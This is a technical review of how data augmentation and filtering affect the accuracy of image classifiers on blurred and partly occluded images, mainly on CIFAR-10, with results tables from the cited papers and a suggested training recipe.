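Most of the average gain from noise training comes from glass blur, where accuracy rose by almost 24 points. On defocus and zoom blur, accuracy changed by about one point in either direction, and on motion blur it fell from 80.8% to 77.2%. These results come from single training runs, but Ford and colleagues found no gain from noise training even on Gaussian blur, so noise is a poor choice for pictures that are out of focus or blurred by movement.

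Adversarial training has a similar pattern but a much larger drop in accuracy on clean images, at nine points. It raised accuracy on Gaussian and glass blur but not on defocus or motion blur.

#### The low-pass filter

The filter in front of the network gave the best average accuracy on blurred images. It keeps only patterns with up to seven cycles across the image in each direction, which is 225 of the 1,024 Fourier components. A blur of σ = 1 reduces all finer patterns to less than 40% of their contrast, so sharp and blurred photographs look much more alike after filtering. With the filter, accuracy on images with Gaussian blur is only three points below accuracy on clean images.

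The filter removes detail from sharp photographs. Compared with AutoAugment, it gains 2.4 points on the average of the five blurs but loses 4.6 points on clean images. It is therefore the better choice only if about two thirds or more of the images are blurred and they don't also have low contrast or impulse noise, on which the filtered network did badly.

#### AutoAugment

AutoAugment raised accuracy on all five blurs and slightly improved accuracy on clean images, making it the best choice in the table for handling both sharp and blurred images.

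However, AutoAugment may include something close to blur. Besides the brightness and contrast changes that Yin and colleagues removed, it has a sharpness operation that softens pictures at low settings. Rotating or shearing an image can also soften it slightly when the software interpolates between pixels. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on mild blur, but we can't tell how much from these results. Retraining without the sharpness operation would show how much of the gain depends on it.

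AutoAugment's gain was also much smaller on large photographs. On ImageNet-C, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on defocus blur only from 50.2% to 54.1%, and lowered accuracy on zoom blur by almost three points. The low-pass filter did better on both, reaching 58.0% on defocus blur and gaining five points on zoom blur. It also raised accuracy on glass blur from 41.9% to 60.0%. ImageNet-C's blurs are stronger when measured in pixels, and the task has 1,000 classes. Either could explain why AutoAugment helped less.

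### Training on blurred images

The direct remedy is to blur some of the training images. Lébl, Šroubek and Flusser (2023), in *Impact of Image Blur on Classification and Augmentation of Deep Convolutional Networks*, confirm that a network trained only on clear images does much worse on blurred ones, and that adding blurred images to the training set largely restores recognition. It is less obvious which blurs to add, in what proportion, and whether training on one type of blur helps with another.

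#### Transfer between types of blur

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet, for three more passes on different mixtures of sharp and blurred photographs. They simulated defocus with discs 2 to 8 pixels in radius, linear motion with straight lines, and camera shake with thousands of random curved paths. They blurred the photographs at a size of 384 pixels on the shorter side.

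The table gives top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

| Test images | Original network | Sharp and defocus, radius 2 to 8 | Only defocus, radius 8 | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
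| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Training on sharp photographs plus a range of defocus blurs recovered 26 of the 30 points of accuracy lost under the strongest defocus, and barely reduced accuracy on sharp photographs. The network trained only on the strongest defocus scored another 1.4 points higher on that blur, but recognised just 16% of sharp photographs.

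Camera shake was the most useful blur to train on, since it improved accuracy on every blur in the table. Defocus training helped with camera shake but slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to direction, since a defocus disc weakens fine patterns equally in all directions, while a straight movement weakens them in only one. The random paths of camera shake include many directions, which is probably why training on it prepared the network for both.

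Training on a mixture of sharp photographs and photographs defocused at radius 4 raised accuracy at radius 8 only from 61.0% to 66.9%. Training with only mild blur is therefore unlikely to protect much against strong blur.

These blurs are mild by CIFAR standards. A disc of radius 8 spreads light about as far as a Gaussian blur of σ = 4, and scaling that from 384 to 32 pixels gives a σ of 0.33, below the mildest setting in CIFAR-10-C. The results are good evidence about transfer between types of blur, but they don't show how much accuracy training can recover when a CIFAR image has lost most of its detail.

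Sharpening the test images before classifying them is an alternative to retraining. Vasiljevic and colleagues gave a deblurring program the exact shape of the blur, which a real user would have to estimate. The original network then scored 87.0% on the strongest defocus, about the same as the 87.2% of the network trained on mixed defocus. But the program took around four minutes per image, so retraining takes far less time for more than a handful of images.

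If the network can't be retrained, its confidence may at least give a warning. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured the entropy of its predictions, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and rises as the probability spreads over more classes. The average entropy rose from 1.18 on sharp photographs to 3.80 on those with the strongest defocus. A camera app could use such a rise to prompt the user to take another picture.

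#### Half sharp, half blurred

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, compared four training schedules with human performance. They used AlexNet and 16 everyday categories of 224-pixel photographs, and trained each version eight times for 60 passes:

- only sharp images
- only blurred images, at σ = 4
- half sharp and half blurred, mixed at random throughout
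- blurred images first, with σ falling from 4 to 0 and only sharp images in the last 20 passes

They also collected 6,817 answers from 170 people online, on sharp and filtered versions of the same test photographs. The blur had a σ of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, which corresponds to 0.6, 1.1 or 2.3 pixels in an image the size of CIFAR's.

Only training on a random mixture of blurred and sharp images gave a tolerance of blur close to that of humans. This tolerance extended to blur stronger than that used in training, and drawing σ at random between 0 and 4 made no significant difference. The network trained only on blurred images worked only near σ = 4. Training on blurred images first and sharp ones later was hardly better than training on sharp images alone, and changing the learning rate or the length of training didn't help.

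This seems to conflict with Dodge and Karam's finding that people stayed well ahead of networks trained on blur, but their task was to tell apart breeds of dog, which requires finer detail than telling a dog from a truck. Yoshihara and colleagues also found a narrower tolerance when they trained AlexNet on 1,000 classes, and when they used VGG-16 or a ResNet-50. The evidence for near-human tolerance therefore comes from broad categories and one old network. CIFAR-10's ten classes are more like those broad categories than like dog breeds, but a modern residual network may still adapt more narrowly to the blur it trained on.

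Every class needs blurred examples. When the researchers left one of the 16 classes without any, the network recognised 19% of that class's blurred test images, against 78% for the other classes. When half the classes had no blurred examples, accuracy on those classes was 5%, below the 6.25% expected from guessing. The network had presumably learned that blurred pictures belonged to the other classes. The same could happen with a training set where, for example, all the blurred pictures show moving animals and all the parked cars are sharp.

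Mixed training also has limits beyond blur. It barely helped classifiers with photographs reduced to their finest detail, and did not help them with photographs that had every other tile covered in grey.

#### Weak and strong mixtures

Jang and Tong tested whether blur training also helps with other distortions. They trained eight convolutional networks on greyscale images from 1,000 ImageNet classes, using one of two mixtures of sharp and blurred images. In the weak mixture, 69.4% of the images were sharp and most of the rest had a blur of σ = 1 pixel, to imitate how often people see things out of focus. In the strong mixture, σ was 0 (sharp), 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels with equal probability.

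The strong mixture made the networks much more accurate on all five blurs of ImageNet-C and on all four types of noise. It also helped with pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic stretching. It did not help with contrast, saturation, spatter, brightness, fog, frost or snow. The weak mixture gave smaller gains, but for every type of distortion.

Blur training helps mainly where the damage is in the fine detail, which is consistent with the frequency account. Because it also helps with noise, while noise training does little for most blurs, someone who expects both could reasonably start with blur training. If fog or low contrast is also expected, the weak mixture, or the strong one combined with another augmentation, looks safer. Colour photographs need a separate test, because a network trained in greyscale cannot use colour when fine detail is lost.

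### Whether to start with blurred images

Babies' vision is blurry at first. Vogelsang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that this helps people learn to recognise whole faces, and supported the idea with a network that trained on blurred faces before sharp ones. If they were right, the order of blurred and sharp training images would matter as well as the mix.

Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and added a schedule that mixed sharp and blurred faces from the start. They used a variant of AlexNet and 100-pixel pictures of 438 people, and tested at blurs from σ = 0 to 4. Blurred-then-sharp had the best accuracy of the original schedules over the whole range, but the mixture did better still.

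Katzhendler and Weinshall then gave both networks 500 passes of mixed training, but first trained one of them for 250 passes on blurred faces alone. That network did worse at every level of blur despite having 50% more training, though they repeated each version only three times. They suggest that the blurred images moved the weights to a poor starting point from which later training could not recover.

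Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, reach the opposite conclusion from experiments on CIFAR-10. Their curriculum has 13 passes at σ = 2, then 27 passes mainly at σ = 1, then 160 passes mainly on sharp images. Earlier blur levels keep returning, in proportion to their number of passes:

$$p_j=\frac{n_j}{\sum_{i\le k}n_i}$$

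Here n_j is the number of passes assigned to blur level j, and p_j is the probability of choosing that level for an image during stage k. In the last stage, 6.5% of the images have a blur of σ = 2 and 13.5% have σ = 1, so 20% are still blurred.

These are their results for a ResNet-18, converted from errors to accuracies. The right-hand column shows the average accuracy over the 15 standard distortions of CIFAR-10-C.

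| Training schedule | Clean accuracy | Average distorted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 94.6 | 75.4 |
| The curriculum | 93.4 | 82.4 |
| 20% of images at σ = 2 throughout | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| 20 passes at σ = 2, then only sharp images | 79.8 | 76.5 |
| Sharp at first, then increasingly blurred | 85.1 | 64.0 |
| All images at σ = 2 throughout | 32.3 | 31.8 |

On distorted images, the curriculum is seven points more accurate than training without blur, but only 0.4 points more accurate than training with a constant mixture. On clean images, it is 0.4 points less accurate than the constant mixture. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the curriculum's average accuracy on distorted images as 81.2% instead of 82.4%, a difference larger than its lead over the constant mixture.

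The curriculum also blurs more images than the constant mixture, about 36% against 20% over all 200 passes, and uses two blur strengths instead of one. A fair test of the order would use the same blurred images in both schedules and shuffle them in one.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Katzhendler and Weinshall compared a blurred start with a mixture, while the main comparison by Raj and colleagues is with no blur at all. Both found that mixing in blurred images helps. What remains in dispute is whether a blurred start does harm, and several differences in design could explain the results:

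- The blurred start took up a third of the training for faces and a fifth for CIFAR-10.
- The face network stayed at one strong blur and then switched to the mixture, while the curriculum reduced the blur in steps.
- The face experiment tested only blurred images (and, in a variant, shrunken ones), while the average on CIFAR-10-C also includes noise, weather and digital distortions.
- AlexNet lacks the shortcuts and batch normalisation of a ResNet-18, so it may find it harder to recover from a bad start.

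The strength of the blur is an unlikely explanation. Relative to image width, σ = 4 on a 100-pixel face corresponds to only 1.3 pixels on a CIFAR image, and the curriculum began with a stronger blur than that.

One of Raj and colleagues' own results supports the warning about starting with blurred images. After 20 training passes on blurred images and 180 on sharp ones, their network reached only 79.8% accuracy on clean images. They attribute this to the network forgetting what it had learned from the blurred images, but that does not explain errors on sharp ones. The cause might instead be a poor starting point or a learning-rate schedule that didn't suit the sudden switch to sharp images.

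The benefit of the curriculum also depends on the network. For ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional design, it raised average accuracy on distorted images by only 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. For a 56-layer ResNet, it lowered clean accuracy by almost four points. On present evidence, a constant mixture is the better default because it is simpler, keeps slightly more clean accuracy and gives nearly the same protection against distortion.

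### Blur in real photographs

All these experiments used artificial blur. To test whether the results apply to real blur, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes. They found the photographs by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". They then compared each network's error on this set with its average error on the four blurs of ImageNet-C.

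| Training of the ResNet-50 | Error on artificial blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Images in the style of paintings | 61 | 56.7 |
| About ten times as much labelled data | 59 | 54.8 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through another network with altered weights. Neither it nor AugMix contains the benchmark's blurs.

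The networks rank in nearly the same order in both columns, so artificial blur is a reasonable guide to which method will work better on real blur. The improvements on real blur were much smaller, however, so artificial blur is a poor guide to their size. The best combination reduced the error by 20 points on artificial blur and by seven on real blur. AugMix alone reduced it by 11 points on artificial blur and by about four on real blur.

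Hendrycks and colleagues say the result validates artificial benchmarks, which is fair for the ranking of methods. But none of the networks had trained directly on Gaussian or defocus blur. A network that had could show a larger gap between the two columns, because it can adapt to the exact shape of an artificial blur. The collection also has no sharp versions of its photographs, so we can't tell how many errors come from the blur and how many from unusual subjects or angles.

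Adversarial training hurt performance on both kinds of blur, although it raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C blurs. This is another reason to repeat a test on larger images before relying on a CIFAR result.

Real blur is hard to study at the size of a CIFAR image. Shrinking a 640-pixel photograph to 32 pixels also shrinks its blur twentyfold, so a clearly visible blur of σ = 5 pixels becomes 0.25 pixels and practically disappears. A test set of real blurred photographs for CIFAR-10 would need pictures blurred almost beyond recognition at full size, or objects that fill only a small part of the frame.

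### A training recipe for CIFAR-10

The experiments support a fairly simple recipe. The exact proportions are suggestions, since no experiment has compared them all on CIFAR-10.

1. Train with flips and crops as usual, and blur half of the images in every class. For Gaussian blur, draw σ at random between 0.5 and 2 pixels. If people can no longer name the objects at σ = 2, lower the maximum. Blur each photograph before adding the border for cropping, so that the black doesn't bleed into the picture.
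2. If the camera or the subject may move, replace about half of the Gaussian blurs with motion blur along random paths. Defocus alone is unlikely to help with straight movement.
3. Keep the same mixture from the first pass to the last, with sharp images always included.
4. Train three alternatives for the same number of passes: flips and crops alone, a mixture with only 20% blurred images, and a low-pass filter in front of the network. Repeat each about five times. Choose between them on images set aside from the training set.
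5. Report clean accuracy and the accuracy for each type and strength of blur. Include settings beyond CIFAR-10-C, such as σ = 1.5, 2 and 3. Check fog and contrast as well, because a gain on blur can hide a loss there.

Training with blur should add little computing time. Raj and colleagues' curriculum, which blurs about a third of the images, lengthened ResNet-18 training by 1%, from 3,729 to 3,768 seconds.

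Training cannot restore a pattern that blur has removed. At σ = 3, a cat and a dog of the same colour and pose may differ only in detail that the image no longer contains. A network that still classifies them correctly more often than people do may be using the background.

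## Cutout and other occlusion: how to test for it and which training helps

Blur weakens fine detail across the whole picture, while a covering square removes everything in one area and leaves the rest unchanged. CIFAR-10-C doesn't include this distortion, so anyone who expects partly covered objects has to build their own test. Building one is harder than it seems because the square hides part of the object and adds something new to the picture, and a network may fail for either reason.

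### Cutout

DeVries and Taylor wanted networks to use the whole picture instead of a few telltale details. Their first version covered the area to which the network had responded most strongly on the previous pass. Covering a random area worked just as well and was simpler, so they settled on this procedure:

1. Normalise the images so that a value of zero stands for the average colour of the training set.
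2. Pick one pixel of the training image at random.
3. Set every value to zero in a square centred on that pixel. For CIFAR-10 the square is 16 pixels wide.
4. Keep the label, train as usual, and pick a new position on the next pass.

A 16-pixel square covers 256 of a CIFAR image's 1,024 pixels, or 25%, but only if all of it lies inside the image. When the centre is near an edge, part of the square falls outside. For a square of side L on an image of width W, the average length inside the image is

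$$L-\frac{L^2}{4W}=16-\frac{256}{128}=14\text{ pixels}$$

The horizontal and vertical positions are independent, so the average covered area is 14 × 14 = 196 pixels, or about 19% of the image. Coverage ranges from 6%, when the square is centered on a corner, to 25%, when the whole square lies inside the image, which happens only 28% of the time.

DeVries and Taylor found that letting the cutout square extend past the edge of the image was critical for good accuracy. They think the network needs some examples in which most of the picture is visible. Keeping the square inside the image but applying it to only half of the images worked about as well.

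When training also used flips and crops, Cutout lowered the average test error from 4.72% to 3.99% for ResNet-18 and from 3.87% to 3.08% for the Wide ResNet. These are errors on clean images, and DeVries and Taylor also chose the size of the square by its effect on clean accuracy. Accuracy rose with the size up to a point, then fell below that of a network trained without Cutout. The best size for CIFAR-100 was 8 pixels. The best size for covered test images may be different.

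*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method similar to Cutout in the same year. In half of the training images, Zhong and colleagues replaced a rectangle covering 2% to 40% of the picture with random pixel values. This lowered the error of a WRN-28-10 from 3.80% to 3.08%. Filling the rectangle with random values or an average colour worked about equally well, and both did better than pure black or white. Changing scattered single pixels instead of a block did not improve accuracy. Zhong and colleagues also report a clear gain on CIFAR-10 test images with added occlusion.

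### CutMix, Mixup and FMix

Cutout throws away part of every training image. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, proposed filling the gap with the same area of another training image and mixing the two labels:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

The mask M is 1 where image A stays visible and 0 inside a rectangle where image B shows. CutMix draws λ at random between 0 and 1 and scales the rectangle's sides to √(1 − λ) times those of the image. If λ is 0.75 and the images are 32 pixels wide and high, a 16-pixel square of a dog picture might replace part of a cat picture, and the label becomes 75% cat and 25% dog. CutMix rectangles can also extend past the image's edge. By the same calculation as for Cutout, they replace about 32% of an image on average.

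Mixup, an older method, blends the two images everywhere:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_A+(1-\lambda)x_B$$

It mixes the labels in the same way. The result looks like a double exposure, with both subjects visible but faint.

FMix cuts and pastes as CutMix does, but with irregular shapes. It generates a random pattern of low spatial frequencies, which has smooth light and dark patches, and thresholds it. The light patches might then show image A and the dark ones image B.

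The methods hardly differ in accuracy on clean images, but the choice between them matters much more when something covers the object. Yun and colleagues tested three of them on CIFAR-10 with a PyramidNet, a residual network that widens gradually with each layer. It scored 96.2% with default training, 96.9% with either Cutout or Mixup, and 97.1% with CutMix. These figures are all slightly inflated because they are the best accuracy reached at any point during training.

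### Accuracy on covered images

Yun and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the centre or the border blacked out, and varied the size of the black area. Training with Cutout or CutMix made the network much more accurate in both tests, while Mixup helped only slightly. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout although its training images contain no blank areas. Training on partly hidden objects therefore seems to matter more than training on images with the same kind of blank area as the test.

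In *AugRmixAT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared several methods of training a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. They covered part of each test image with either a block of zeros or a piece of another object. Because the pasted object can also be a correct answer, they counted a prediction in that test as correct if the right class was among the network's top two guesses. The last column is the average over all 19 distortions of CIFAR-10-C.

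| Training | Clean | Covered with zeros | Covered with an object | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Mixup | 97.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| CutMix | 96.9 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 71.0 |
| AugMix | 96.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Adversarial | 87.1 | 56.5 | 66.2 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial with Mixup | 95.3 | 69.6 | 78.9 | 87.7 |

Liu and colleagues say the standard network was trained without augmentation, but its accuracy on clean images is typical of a Wide ResNet trained with flips and crops.

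Training with CutMix reduced the accuracy drop caused by a block of zeros from 18 points to six. AugMix, which gave the best result on CIFAR-10-C, barely helped when part of the image was covered.

#### Adversarial training and occlusion

Adversarial training made the network less robust to occlusion. The adversarially trained network lost almost 31 points of accuracy when a block of zeros covered part of the image, compared with 18 for the standard network, so its lower accuracy on clean images explains only part of its poor result. Adding Mixup to adversarial training restored most of the clean accuracy, but the network still lost almost 26 points under occlusion.

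The experiment doesn't show why. Adversarial training may make a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on broad patterns, as the heat maps of Yin and colleagues suggest, and a large blank area changes a picture's broad pattern. This would also fit the large drops in accuracy that adversarially trained networks show on fog and low contrast.

#### Masks and blends

A second paper, *RandoMix* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), compared methods that blend two images with methods that cut and paste through a mask. ResizeMix, one of the mask methods, shrinks the whole second image and pastes it onto the first. The researchers trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and covered parts of the test images with blocks of zeros. These are their results, converted from errors to accuracies.

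| Training | Type | Clean | Covered | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | – | 80.7 | 57.5 | 50.6 |
| Mixup | Blend | 82.5 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| CutMix | Mask | 82.5 | 66.6 | 47.1 |
| FMix | Mask | 81.4 | 71.0 | 48.4 |
| ResizeMix | Mask | 82.9 | 72.7 | 49.6 |

All three mask methods improved accuracy on covered images and slightly lowered average accuracy on the other distortions. Mixup lowered accuracy on covered images and raised the average on the other distortions. But it had raised accuracy on covered CIFAR-10 images by almost four points, so its effect on accuracy under occlusion is probably small and depends on the dataset.

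RandoMix avoids the trade-off by picking one of the four methods at random for each batch. It reached 72.3% on covered images and 57.8% on CIFAR-100-C, close to the best single method on each.

#### No gain on CIFAR-10-C

The benefit of Cutout does not extend to the standard distortions either. In the AugMix experiments by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, four network designs averaged 30.2% error on CIFAR-10-C when trained with Cutout and 29.0% without it.

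This may be because the uncovered part of a training image stays sharp and clean, so the network can keep relying on fine detail, which is lost under noise or blur. The CutMix results in *AugRmixAT* fit this explanation. Accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 47% to 21%, but accuracy under spatter, which hides parts of the picture behind drops, rose from 86% to 92%.

### When a square looks like a truck

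All these tests measure accuracy after covering part of the image. *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2022) argues that this is an unfair measure of robustness to occlusion.

They give the example of two networks that tell cats from trucks. One recognises cats only by their pointed ears, while the other uses the whole animal. If a large rectangle covers the ears, the first network fails because the ears are missing. The second still has enough information to recognise the cat, but it may fail too because the rectangle has long, straight edges like a truck's. Its accuracy would then drop just as much as the first network's.

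#### The data interference index

To detect this problem, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett count which classes the additional wrong answers name. If covering an image only removed information, the errors might spread over many classes. If most of them name the same class in every training run, the covering patch probably contains something that the network associates with that class. Their data interference index is

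$$\mathrm{DI}=\mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{c^{\,r}_{\max}}{\sum_c c^{\,r}}\;\mathbb{E}_{r'}\left[c^{\,r'}_{\max}\right]\right]$$

For training run r, cʳ is the increase in wrong predictions of class c, scaled by the number of classes. Classes with a decrease don't count. The subscript "max" marks the class with the largest average increase over all runs. The fraction is that class's share of the increase, so it would be 0.6 if 600 of 1,000 additional wrong predictions were "truck". The second factor is that class's average increase.

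The index is high when occlusion causes many errors and most of the wrong predictions are for the same class across runs. It has no fixed threshold, so it is useful only for comparisons. Gaussian noise gave an index of 0.09 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about the same as assigning the wrong answers to classes at random.

Rectangular patches gave much higher values, and the favoured class was "truck". When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett removed trucks from the dataset and retrained, the favoured class became "ship", so the bias isn't specific to one class.

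The index does depend on the filler. With very large black patches, it was 2.20 for a network trained with CutMix and 1.25 for the ordinary network. With patches cut from CIFAR-100 images, it was only 0.08 for the CutMix network and 0.18 for the ordinary one. CutMix training contains many pasted pictures but no black rectangles, which may explain why the CutMix network coped so much better with image patches than with black ones.

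#### iOcclusion

As a fairer measure, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett propose interplay occlusion, or iOcclusion. It compares accuracy on training and test images before and after covering p% of the pixels:

$$\mathrm{iOcclusion}_p=\left|\frac{A(D^p_{\text{train}})-A(D^p_{\text{test}})}{A(D_{\text{train}})-A(D_{\text{test}})}\right|$$

A is accuracy, D is a set of whole images, and Dᵖ is the same set with p% of each image covered. A network normally does better on its training images than on new ones. The idea is that a robust network still recognises its training images when they are partly covered, so it keeps this advantage. A fragile network's accuracy falls towards chance on both training and new images, so the advantage disappears.

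The patch also affects both sets, so some of its influence should cancel out. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett use Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each area contributed to a prediction, to choose which pixels to cover. They cover the most important pixels in about half of the batches and the least important in the others.

A ResNet-18 was tested five times with each kind of training. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with patterned patches covering 30% of the pixels.

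| Training | Interference index | Accuracy when covered | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.67 | 48.0 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.98 | 58.7 | 0.57 |
| Random masks | 0.39 | 60.8 | 1.20 |
| CutMix | 0.14 | 76.6 | 1.09 |
| FMix | 0.15 | 78.0 | 1.46 |

The random-mask network is trained with a variant of FMix that draws three irregular masks before training and reuses them throughout, instead of making new ones. Its accuracy is only slightly higher than Mixup's and 16 points below CutMix's, but its iOcclusion result is slightly better than CutMix's. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett conclude that the network copes well with missing information and that the patch misleads it.

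That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The iOcclusion scores of the random-mask and CutMix networks vary by about 0.2 between training runs, which is more than the difference between the two networks. A network that has seen only three masks may also simply be worse at handling other shapes.

#### Limits of iOcclusion

The larger problem is that iOcclusion depends on a difference between two accuracies, not on how high they are. For example, three networks could each have 100% accuracy on whole training images and 95% on whole test images.

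| Network | Covered training images | Covered test images | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 93 | 1.0 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 2.0 |
| C | 95 | 94 | 0.2 |

Network B has the best score and by far the worst accuracy. Network C is the most accurate on covered test images but has almost the same score as the ordinary network in the real experiment. The measure works only if a smaller difference means that both accuracies have collapsed, and someone has to check that separately.

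Something like case B occurs in the real results for FMix, where covering 30% of the pixels widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.6 to 7.3 points. The score rises above 1 because the network does worse on covered test images than on covered training images, which does not benefit a user.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which a network can only memorise. With half of each image covered, the network trained with FMix scored more than three times as high as the ordinary one, and more than half as high as an FMix network trained on correct labels. They count the difference between the two random-label networks as a strength of the score, because accuracy on test images is at chance for both. But this also shows that a network can get a respectable score and still be useless on new photographs.

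For most purposes, accuracy on covered images is the better main measure. A driver-assistance system that mistakes a covered cat for a truck has made an error whatever the cause. The interference index is a useful addition because it shows when a result depends on the patch. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett recommend testing directly with the likely occluders when these are known, as in a factory or a clinic.

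### Real occluders and people

Real objects are rarely hidden by black squares. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test made from video frames in which other objects naturally block the view. It has about 88,000 images in 23 classes, mostly animals, grouped by whether none, up to half, or more than half of the object is hidden.

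Twenty people classified 200 images each, and the researchers excluded two who did unusually badly. The models were trained on ImageNet and then on uncovered images from the new dataset. ResNeXt is a residual network with parallel paths in each block, and Swin is a vision transformer that compares patches within small windows.

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
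| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 with CutMix | 77.2 | 63.6 | 58.2 |

People lost almost 15 points of accuracy when more than half of the object was hidden, so part of a network's loss is unavoidable. Swin came within three points of human accuracy. The ResNet-50 was far behind, but it was already almost 19 points behind on uncovered images, and occlusion lowered its accuracy by only about three points more than it lowered people's.

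#### CutMix on real and artificial occluders

The result for CutMix is disappointing. Each column has only 184 images, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the full test set of about 26,000 images shows the same pattern. The full set also allows a comparison with artificial occluders, which Kassaw and colleagues added to the uncovered images. These are the accuracies when more than half of the object is hidden.

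| Occluder | ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-50 with CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 49.6 | 48.0 |
| Black box | 57.4 | 55.6 |
| Box of random noise | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| Box with a zebra pattern | 26.7 | 48.4 |
| Pasted objects | 51.0 | 54.5 |

CutMix raised accuracy by almost 22 points when a zebra pattern covered the object and by about four points when other objects covered it, but it did not help with real occlusion. The network seems to have learned to ignore distracting patches more than to recognise objects from their parts.

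This result suggests that the large CIFAR gains may not carry over to real photographs, but it doesn't refute them. CutMix also lowered accuracy on uncovered images from 81.1% to 78.5%, so it may have suited this training poorly. The CIFAR networks were trained with CutMix from the start, while these networks had already been trained on ImageNet. The images with real occlusion are also different video frames from the uncovered ones, so their scenes and poses differ too.

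#### Artificial occluders as a substitute

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones for ranking models. Their statistical test shows clearly that the rankings agree more than would be expected by chance, but two rankings can pass this test and still disagree badly about one model. One vision transformer ranked eighth of 14, with 65.9% accuracy, when real occluders hid up to half of the object, but last, with 36.7%, when the occluders were black boxes.

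Tests with artificial squares can therefore separate good models from poor ones, but they are less reliable for detecting small differences, such as the effect of changing one augmentation.

The shape of the occluder also matters. Kassaw and colleagues covered images with thin lines and grids, like a view through a fence, and compared Swin with a new group of people. Swin was close to human accuracy with solid grey boxes, but fell well behind with lines and grids that hid the same share of the image. In a second test, the model did worse relative to people with scattered blocks of 1 to 4 pixels than with blocks of 8 or 16 pixels. Each test had only five participants with 50 images each, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Another benchmark, CIFAR-10-C-bar, includes a checkerboard pattern of covered areas.

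### Patch Mixing and recent results

Vision transformers generally cope better with occlusion than convolutional networks do. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) tried to give convolutional networks the same ability through an augmentation called Patch Mixing. It divides a training image into a 7 by 7 grid, replaces randomly chosen cells with those of another image, and mixes the labels in proportion. During training, they switched at random between Patch Mixing, Mixup and CutMix.

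On ImageNet test images with such patches inserted, a ConvNeXt trained with Patch Mixing matched an ordinary Swin. Without Patch Mixing, it fell far behind as the number of patches grew. The gain on more natural occluders was much smaller. On ImageNet photographs with pasted objects such as drones and popcorn, the smallest ConvNeXt's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 48.9%, while an ordinary Swin of similar size reached 56.5%.

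Lee and colleagues also photographed about 40 household objects behind wooden blocks and pieces of cardboard. On these photographs, the smallest ConvNeXt gained two points with Patch Mixing and the next larger one gained nothing. The researchers conclude that Patch Mixing helps convolutional networks and not transformers, but one of the Swin transformers gained the most, almost four points. With so few objects, differences of this size are weak evidence for or against that conclusion.

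The 2025 paper *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* also found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. It recommends training with masks that imitate the expected occluders, such as grids, streaks of rain and sliding blocks.

In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) separated the effect of missing information from that of distraction. They trained a DINOv2 model to distinguish 196 types of car and covered up to 90% of each test image. Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy much more than plain grey areas of the same shape, with smoke in between. Attention maps showed that the model often focused on the leaves or rubble, but stayed focused on the visible parts of the car when the covering was grey.

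Their remedy has three steps:

1. A second program compares the image with uncovered reference pictures and marks the areas that look unusual. It doesn't need to know what the occluder is.
2. The system paints the marked areas grey, which removes the distracting pattern.
3. It estimates how much of the image is covered and chooses a classifier trained for that amount.

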